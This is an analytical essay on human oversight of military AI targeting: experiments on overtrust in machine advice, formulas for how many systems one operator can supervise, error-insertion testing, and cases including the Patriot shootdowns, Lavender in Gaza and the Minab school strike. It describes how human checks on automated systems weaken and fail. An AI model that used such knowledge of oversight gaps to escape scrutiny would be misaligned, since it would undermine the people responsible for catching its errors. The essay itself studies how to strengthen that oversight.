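
*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people would change their minds about a simulated drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

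The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's answers were random and would contradict half of theirs, regardless of who was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

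If a person is right 65% of the time, a machine that disagrees at random will be right in only about 35% of the disagreements. The participants got no feedback that could have taught them this. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching to the robot's answer made sense given those beliefs, but they had no good reason to hold them, because the robot had described itself as fallible and nobody had shown them a record of its past answers.

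People were more likely to give in to the robot when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in that answer at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. The robot's appearance mattered much less. A humanoid that talked and gestured changed people's minds in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

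These figures do not predict how often a drone crew would defer to software. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit people with military expertise. A crew can usually zoom in or fly another pass, whereas the participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could often check the answer for themselves. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail, and some of these features were hard to see.

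After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the survey's factual questions about AI. Those who ranked highest in knowledge and experience were therefore mostly people who had used AI or heard a lot about it, and few were experts.

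*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%.

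Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion looks doubtful because they count advice as followed only when the participant switched to it. Their calculation for cadets uses 516 trials. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of those rounds included advice from an algorithm, which would produce about 524 trials in total. The 516 must therefore include many in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. These trials appear to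 count as rejections, even though the cadet had no reason to switch. The true rate of rejecting good advice could be much lower.

The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helps, but accept that they have not proved it. The cadets had more AI background than the civilians, but in the adjusted analysis it did not predict who followed wrong advice. That analysis tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, and had already won places at a selective academy.

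The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. The officer using the invented decision aid makes such an error if the list omits a gun position and the officer never looks for it.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July, studies decisions about whether destroying a target is worth the harm to bystanders. Cadets who identify an aircraft do not have to make that decision. Shereshevsky, who carried out the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting aid.

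Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

The result counts against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But comparing two sources of advice cannot show whether people trust either of them too much. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that colleagues recommend and 70% of those that software recommends, when only 60% of each deserve approval. The officers are more sceptical of the software but still approve too many of its recommendations. To measure over-reliance directly, researchers need to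 include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the officers approve. A reader commenting on Schneier's post also cautioned that personnel may behave differently when researchers are observing them.

The Israeli results are compatible with those of Holbrook and colleagues because the two groups were making different decisions. Holbrook's participants were unsure what they had seen and the robot offered an answer, whereas the Israeli personnel had to judge whether a strike was acceptable. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, also found that people resisted a machine's opinion on moral questions. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the system was useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice. None of the participants with a robot adviser said they had followed it blindly,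 but this is weak evidence because few people would admit to doing so.

If this difference is general, officers may question software's strike recommendations but accept its labels for objects on the ground. An officer could then think hard about whether to shell an artillery piece without realizing that the software had mislabeled a tractor.

The choice of participants also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks suited to their work. Many of the other nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and had them judge, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers have a reason to finish quickly and little reason to check the software. Soldiers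 have more at stake, but a tired officer with a long list may also want to finish quickly.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Participants in these experiments considered one decision at a time, but armies want one person to supervise several systems. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported in September 2026. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time.

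Robotics researchers estimate the number of systems one person can supervise with a simple formula:

*number of systems* = (*time a system can be left alone* ÷ *time each check takes*) + 1

If a drone can safely fly unwatched for 60 seconds and each check takes 5 seconds, an operator can check twelve other drones before returning to the first, and so can supervise 13 in total. If each check takes 40 seconds, the formula gives 2.5, which in practice means two drones.

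Thirteen is a maximum because it leaves the operator no time to spare between checks. If one drone needs 30 seconds of attention instead of 5, each of the other twelve flies for 85 seconds without a check. The operator also needs time to remember what each drone was doing. If that takes 5 seconds, every check takes 10 and the maximum falls to seven.

How long an operator can leave a drone unchecked depends on where it is. Over an empty desert it might be ten minutes, but beside a road it might be less than one, because a bus can reach the target in that time. Automatic limits can help, since a drone that reliably stays within its assigned area needs fewer position checks, but the operator still has to check the target it has selected.

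Some checks take longer because the question is harder. *Who is controlling whom* describes a drone that may be carrying a bomb towards a stadium. A defence system calculates where to bring the drone down with the least harm, and an operator can confirm the site or choose another. To find a better site, the operator would need to consider the drone's path, where people live and where the defending drones are, all while the drone approaches the stadium.

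In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people each guided several simulated aircraft past enemy fire. They could accept, reject or ignore route recommendations from an artificial teammate. An overloaded operator may ignore many recommendations, which is dangerous if an armed system attacks unless someone objects.

### When better software leaves more errors

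The formula counts checks, but a check is useful only if the person notices what is wrong. The rate of errors that get past both the machine and the person is

*remaining error* = *machine's error rate* × (1 − *share of errors the person catches*)

Suppose 10% of the decision aid's recommendations are wrong and the officer catches 90% of those errors, so 1% of all recommendations are wrong and go uncaught. An update then cuts the software's error rate to 2%. The officer now sees few errors, pays less attention and catches only 30% of them. Uncaught errors rise to 1.4% of recommendations, so the brigade attacks more wrong targets per thousand recommendations than it did with the worse software.

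| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the officer catches | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 5 | 0% | 5 |

Better software reduces the remaining error unless the share of errors that people miss grows by a larger factor than the software's error rate falls. In the example, the updated software makes one-fifth as many errors, but the officer misses 70% of them instead of 10%, a sevenfold increase, so more errors remain. The update would be an improvement if the officer still caught more than half of the errors, or if the software's error rate fell below 1%, even if the officer then caught none.

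The numbers are invented, but there is evidence that people catch fewer errors as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People also miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment based on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of the tools they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The participants had no advice from a machine, so the figures may not apply to an officer with a decision aid.

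Checking can also do harm when the software is right. If the officer in the second row of the table rejects 5% of the updated software's 980 correct recommendations, the checks prevent six wrong attacks but leave 49 real gun positions firing at friendly soldiers. Rejecting correct output can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what their combat system had correctly told them. So an army with very accurate software has a reasonable argument for lighter checks, but only if it knows how accurate the software is against the current enemy.

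A system with a lower error rate than human analysts can also cause more wrong attacks if it recommends far more targets. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If 1% of the analysts' recommendations were wrong, there would be one wrong target. If the AI system's error rate were half that, there would be about 91. Shereshevsky himself worries that even lawful attacks could become much more destructive at this pace, because armies used to hold back partly for lack of targets.

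### Explanations and statements of confidence

Designers often respond to misplaced trust by adding explanations to the software's recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, more information made personnel as willing to act on the software's recommendation as on an intelligence officer's. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing a figure in the paper, describes the additional information as three points of source data.

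Greater willingness to approve a recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation is good. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is more useful when it gives the officer something to check. For example, an officer who reads "last seen nine hours ago" has a reason to request a new image. If the software has matched a tractor with the wrong examples, being told "92% match with stored examples" doesn't help the officer.

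Reading explanations also takes time. If the officer spends 5 seconds on each of the three pieces of source data for each position, a list of 400 positions takes an extra 100 minutes. With a new list every hour, the headquarters would need two more officers just to read the explanations.

A statement of confidence takes little time to read. In the aircraft experiment, each adviser came with a description of how much it had been tested. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Comparable civilians changed nearly the same share in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets were therefore paying attention to the sort of evidence testers produce.

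The researchers assigned the advisers' descriptions at random, so those described as "extensively tested" were no more likely to be right. Cadets followed the label because they had no reason to think it was misleading. An officer could make the same mistake if the software were still labeled "extensively tested" after the enemy started using a new decoy.

Other features of an interface can affect trust even if they don't indicate how accurate the system is. In the simulation with several aircraft, people trusted artificial teammates more when they had a low rank and seemed human-like. Holbrook and colleagues also found that talking robots were slightly more persuasive than a text box. A headquarters can avoid these effects, without losing any time, by giving the software no rank or personality.

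### Training and independent judgement

At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer and scholar of military ethics, called for more AI education across the forces and specialised training for people who use targeting systems. The West Point results are encouraging, but the nine-country survey suggests that people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing, so a two-hour course might move soldiers from mild suspicion to over-reliance. Neither experiment tested the effect of a course, because the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge. A better test would assign soldiers at random to different courses and measure how many inserted errors they caught.

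Another remedy is to make people think for themselves before they accept the machine's answer. Both Holbrook and Kahn had participants record an answer before seeing any advice, but Holbrook's participants abandoned theirs most of the time when the advice disagreed. Recording a first answer helps little when the person has no solid evidence for it.

Holbrook and colleagues point to better results from Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who studied people planning healthy meals. Their interface used "cognitive forcing functions", features that encourage people to reason before accepting advice. Examples include a compulsory pause and advice that appears only on request. These features reduced overtrust, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying such features where lives are at stake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the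 most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the software's output and check it independently.

Independent verification takes much longer than pressing a button. If a quick look at each position on the decision aid's list takes 5 seconds and an independent judgement takes 40, the officer can look at 400 positions in 33 minutes but would need nearly four and a half hours to judge them independently. The brigade would need five officers to keep up with an hourly list. For the drones, supervising 26 of them takes two operators with 5-second checks and 13 with 40-second checks.

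An army could instead require an officer to judge a random tenth of the list independently. Forty full checks and 360 quick ones take 57 minutes, which one officer could just about manage. The brigade could then estimate how often the officer and the software disagree, and the officer would stay in practice. Most errors would still get only a quick check.

### Inserting errors on purpose

Airport security scanners sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then show the screener whether they spotted it. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they catch. In laboratory work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

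Suppose the decision aid's list of 400 positions contains eight real errors, and testers add 16 false positions every hour. The officer then sees 24 errors among 416 positions, which raises the error rate from 2% to nearly 6%. Reviewing the additions at 5 seconds each takes only 80 seconds. The software must alert the officer to each test item straight away and block any order to fire on it, without fail.

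The results would also show how well the officer is supervising. If the officer catches 45 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Testers can only insert kinds of error they already know about, and officers may learn to recognise the inserted errors. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether the officer would catch an error caused by an enemy's new decoy.

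Neither the West Point nor the Israeli experiment tested this method, so its value for targeting is still a guess based on baggage screening. A brigade could use it to measure the share of inserted errors that officers catch at different workloads. If an officer caught 90% at 40 positions an hour but 30% at 400, the commander would have a reason to shorten the list or assign more officers.

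## How gradual delegation changes what operators understand

A headquarters can measure how well an officer currently supervises a decision aid by inserting false positions into the aid's list, but the result may soon be out of date. As the software takes over more of the work, the officer gets less practice at reading images, and colleagues who once did the job without it move to other posts. Each transfer of a function can look harmless compared with the previous year's arrangement, but after several transfers, the people in charge may know much less about what they are approving.

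### Practice, information, staff and standards

People lose some skills faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than they were used to. The pilots could still scan their instruments and steer by hand fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step of the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

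A study from Polish hospitals looked at work closer to that of an officer with a decision aid. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors who had started using software that points out growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. A similar decline is plausible among soldiers who search images for guns, but the evidence for it comes from comparisons like these.

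An army can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if no individual forgets it. If analysts spend three years in a post, then three years after the decision aid takes over identification, nobody in the brigade will have done that job there unaided. Individual officers may score as well as they did when they arrived, but the brigade will have lost the people who knew, for example, that the enemy often parked broken tractors beside real guns.

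Skilled operators can do little to catch a machine's errors without something to check it against. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose some 34 hours earlier, and the system had started estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers kept checking the plotted position, but the plot came from the same faulty system. A separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge could have shown them the error, but they did not compare its position with the plot.

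The officer with the decision aid could end up in the same position. Suppose the officer used to telephone the drone crew about doubtful sightings, and the crew's reports now go straight into the aid. If the software misreads the drone video, its summary of the crew's report may repeat the mistake, and the officer will see what look like two independent sources agreeing. Human Rights Watch argues that such a decision-maker applies the law to a picture of the situation they cannot test. This is a sound description of the danger, but it does not establish how often headquarters have given up their other sources.

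Software also saves time, which lets an army improve its checks, reduce its staff or process more targets. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimate covered efficiency, so it does not show whether the smaller staff would catch as many mistakes. That staff would also need nearly 2,000 more people to return to the old method.

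Finally, people tend to judge a new arrangement against the one they have, not the one they started with. Suppose a brigade accepts any change to the decision aid that lets through at most 10% more wrong targets than the existing arrangement. After seven such changes, the error rate could be 1.95 times (1.1⁷) the original, although every change passed. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, as NDTV describes it, presents AI that initiates actions as the next stage after present practice. Outside the armed forces, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with experts on AI security and intelligence, reports that operators review the work of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but it can be compared with several decades of experience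 in air defence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system uses a radar and computers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software tracked objects, classified them from their speed, height and path, and ranked them by threat. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member had to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fired unless the crew stopped it. The designers had good reason to include the automatic mode, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to act.

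On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed the supposed missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply.

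The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for one of the query modes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily get a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had taught them little about false alarms. They were therefore in the loop and could refuse to fire, but they had almost nothing on which to base a refusal.

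A few days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, but nobody died. Then, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. The software had misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes an officer ordering the launchers to be ready in case the ballistic missile was real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although the officer had not ordered an attack. If this account is right, the crew had misunderstood which of their actions would start an attack.

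The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the missile defence a success, with eight confirmed hits and one probable hit in nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the radars millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If one observation in a million led to a dangerous mistake, a few million observations would produce several. The crews had learned to trust software built for heavy missile attacks, and were using it in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

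John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a study of the crews' part in the shootdowns. He blamed poor training and "undisciplined automation", by which he meant that designers had automated functions, and the Army had adopted them, without working out what the crew would still have to do. According to Hawley, tests before the war had already exposed classification errors, but the Army did not use those results to teach crews when to doubt the system. Crews trusted Patriot partly because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, when it appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles.

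The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control through new software, displays and training. The Army added harder training for some crews. But about a decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's test office still reported that training did not prepare Patriot operators for complex engagements. The Army had changed the equipment and procedures, but keeping a skill requires a continuing supply of experienced people.

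The inquiries show that crews lacked the knowledge and independent information they needed to challenge the machine's output, which is enough to make formal approval a weak safeguard. They do not prove that skills had declined, because nobody had measured the same crews' judgement before and after automation.

### When the crew was wrong and the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

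The Navy's investigators found that the crew had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. One operator probably linked the airliner with a military signal from the airport it had just left. Another checked a list of scheduled flights but missed this one. The investigators also criticised the displays, because crew members had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. They recommended showing the change directly.

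If the Army trained every crew to be more suspicious of software, it might prevent another Tornado incident but cause another Flight 655, because the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe Aegis. More automation might even have helped that crew, if the system had sounded a warning when someone reported that a climbing aircraft was descending. Both crews needed a quick way to check a claim against separate evidence. The Patriot crew had no working link to such evidence, and the *Vincennes* crew misread the evidence it had.

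### Has air defence lowered the standard of control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that the use of air defence systems has quietly set a low standard for human control elsewhere. Designers have added automated functions to these systems for decades. Operators now supervise software they only partly understand, with limited information about the situation and sometimes only seconds to intervene. As armed forces keep using the systems this way, their practice comes to define how much human control is acceptable, without any parliament or treaty conference having to decide it.

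American policy offers some support for this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts certain supervised systems from its special senior review. These include systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks and that select and engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles, not people. Officials could write the exemption with little controversy because such weapons were already in service, and states had not given them up after the *Vincennes* and Patriot deaths.

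Bode and Watts make a good case that armed forces accept less human involvement than they used to, but this doesn't show that people near the weapon are less safe. In July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily mistook American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers for German bombers and shot down 23 of them, even though people performed nearly every step of identification and firing. A modern crew is less involved than those gunners were, but may make far fewer mistakes. Showing that safety has declined would require error rates from before and after automation, measured in comparable conditions.

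They also have to explain how a standard for air defence spreads to attacks on the ground. A ship's crew can justify automatic fire against an object approaching at several times the speed of sound, since waiting could kill them. An officer choosing a building to bomb usually has more time, and the building may be full of people who pose no threat. States could therefore accept automatic fire in air defence but reject it for ground attacks. The standard could plausibly spread when officials cite an existing system as a precedent, but others can challenge that choice each time.

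### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most detailed account of gradual delegation in ground targeting comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender appeared in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him the system had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

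According to his sources, the army had previously reserved this kind of individual targeting for senior commanders, and officers carefully confirmed each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it began targeting junior members this way too, which required far more names than officers could check as carefully. Staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and judged about 90% correct. The army then approved the list for general use, and officers no longer had to study the data behind each name.

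One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval". This check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the check would miss most of those 3,700 people.

The officer also said that he handled dozens of targets a day. Reviewing sixty targets for 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, and reviewing them for three minutes each would take three hours. He surely had other duties, but these numbers alone do not show that the quantity of targets forced him to look so briefly. His commanders had apparently accepted the sample as a substitute for a closer look, as one would expect if the previous step had reset the standard.

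The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to journalists, it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and Israeli rules.

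Some of the disagreement may be about the gap between written rules and daily practice, since an army can require an independent examination that a tired officer performs in 20 seconds. That would not reconcile the accounts of what Lavender does. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders have not seen the logs of how long officers spent and what they opened. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and says they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This strengthens the concern about the data but does not confirm that 20 seconds was typical.

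### A thousand targets in a day

American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. This figure isn't comparable to the 20 seconds in Gaza, because it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Many people can review targets at once, and they can start weeks before a war.

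The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades and that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Human approval usually came from a three-star commander after lawyers had reviewed the target. US Central Command, which covers the region, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March.

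Twenty-five analysts working 40 hours each could spend an hour on each of 1,000 known targets. A war also produces new targets that nobody can review weeks ahead, and specialists may need much longer than an hour to check a target properly. But the speed of the first day alone did not justify skipping a fresh review of buildings that had been on a list for years. According to the Post, three people who knew the vetting process said that older targets may not have received one.

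One of the buildings struck that morning was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, around 120 of them schoolchildren, according to the Iranian figures in Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, though other counts are higher. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016 and that it had a play area by 2017. Military Times reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

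### What investigators have established about Minab

A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault. Just Security, a legal-analysis site, explains that missile fragments and video also point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to operate. According to the site, the preliminary finding was that the error came from an outdated label in the records of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the Pentagon's database of potential targets.

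People disagree about what the label was. One person told the Post that officials had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. The UN mission reported that the United States failed to verify intelligence suggesting that a senior commander was at the site. The mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and that the attack was a war crime. US officials say their operations follow the law of armed conflict, and President Trump has said nobody attacked the school on purpose.

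Several more damaging claims come from press reports and anonymous sources. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 senators cited reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst reportedly recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database, and others then reviewed the site several times without correcting it there. The senators treated all this as unconfirmed and demanded the full investigation.

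Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of his sources say senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. If so, this part of the failure resembles the *Vincennes* more than Patriot, because people went ahead despite information in the computer system that should have made them stop.

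The public evidence on AI is less clear. Maven helped suggest and rank targets in the campaign, but the accounts available outside the investigation do not show what it did with this school. It could have passed on an old entry, as any database would have. It could have moved the school up the list, or made an uncertain record look more reliable by placing it beside fresh ones. Its speed could also have led commanders to approve more targets than their analysts could check.

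Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told the New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause of the strike and suggested human error instead. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Project Maven was responsible. These sources may want to protect a valuable programme, but the age of the mistake supports them, since the site had changed by 2016 and Maven did not start until 2017.

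In October 2026, however, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gave a different account, citing a Bloomberg investigation. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI was among the causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. This is compatible with an old human error, since software can help carry a mistake from a neglected record to a missile launch. But the Pentagon has not released the reported findings. Officials called the investigation ongoing, while people familiar with the plans said the Pentagon meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections.

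The delay also affects people who are still choosing targets, because an analyst who does not know why the last target was wrong is less likely to recognise the next wrong one. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment. Cohen's sources say that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, although it would normally follow a strike of this importance and bring together all the relevant intelligence. They also say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

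The staff responsible for preventing such mistakes had also shrunk. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told Ynet News (*Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*) that the office had been updating the list of sites US forces must not attack, and that this work stopped after Hegseth cut the office. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that only one person there was working on civilian harm, but gave no other figure. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed wider problems in May 2026, including lost or reassigned staff and an end to funding for a platform for managing data on civilian harm.

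Minab shows what can happen when the number of targets rises while fewer people maintain the records that every targeting system depends on, whether or not it uses AI. The case does not prove that automation leads to staff cuts, since none of these accounts shows that the Pentagon cut the office because software had taken over its work.

### What delegation can give back

Better software might have saved the school by comparing the old target entry with later satellite images and detecting the new wall and play area. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the congressional hearing in September that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, Military Times reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that the Pentagon hopes to use AI to close the gaps that investigators found. If such a program flagged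 50 of 1,000 targets as possible schools or clinics, spending four hours on each flagged target would take 200 hours, or a week's work for five analysts.

Delegating to software that only raises doubts is also safer than delegating to software that proposes attacks. If the software that raises doubts wrongly flags a depot as a school, an analyst loses some time. The remaining danger is that analysts stop looking at the 950 targets it did not flag, so someone would still have to examine a sample of them.

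Delegation need not make people passive. The pilots in Casner's study did better when they stayed mentally involved, and a commander can require that involvement by asking officers to predict what the software will recommend. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more precancerous growths when they use AI. For a hospital, that benefit may outweigh some loss of unaided skill, since the software is usually available. A brigade has less reason to rely on its software when an enemy is trying to jam its links and deceive that software.

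Armed forces can take functions back as well. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It resumed the training in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack the satellites. The method had survived in textbooks, and the sextants still worked. Rebuilding a staff of 2,000 targeting specialists would be harder, as would recovering knowledge of an enemy's habits that nobody had written down.

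Evidence could settle much of this dispute. To test whether delegation frees attention, researchers could check records to see whether officers spend the time saved on doubtful targets or simply on more targets. To test whether it lowers error rates, they could compare similar strikes, with investigators checking a random sample of the places hit, not only those that attract journalists. The Pentagon does not have to state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA has proposed adding that information, which would at least give researchers a starting point.

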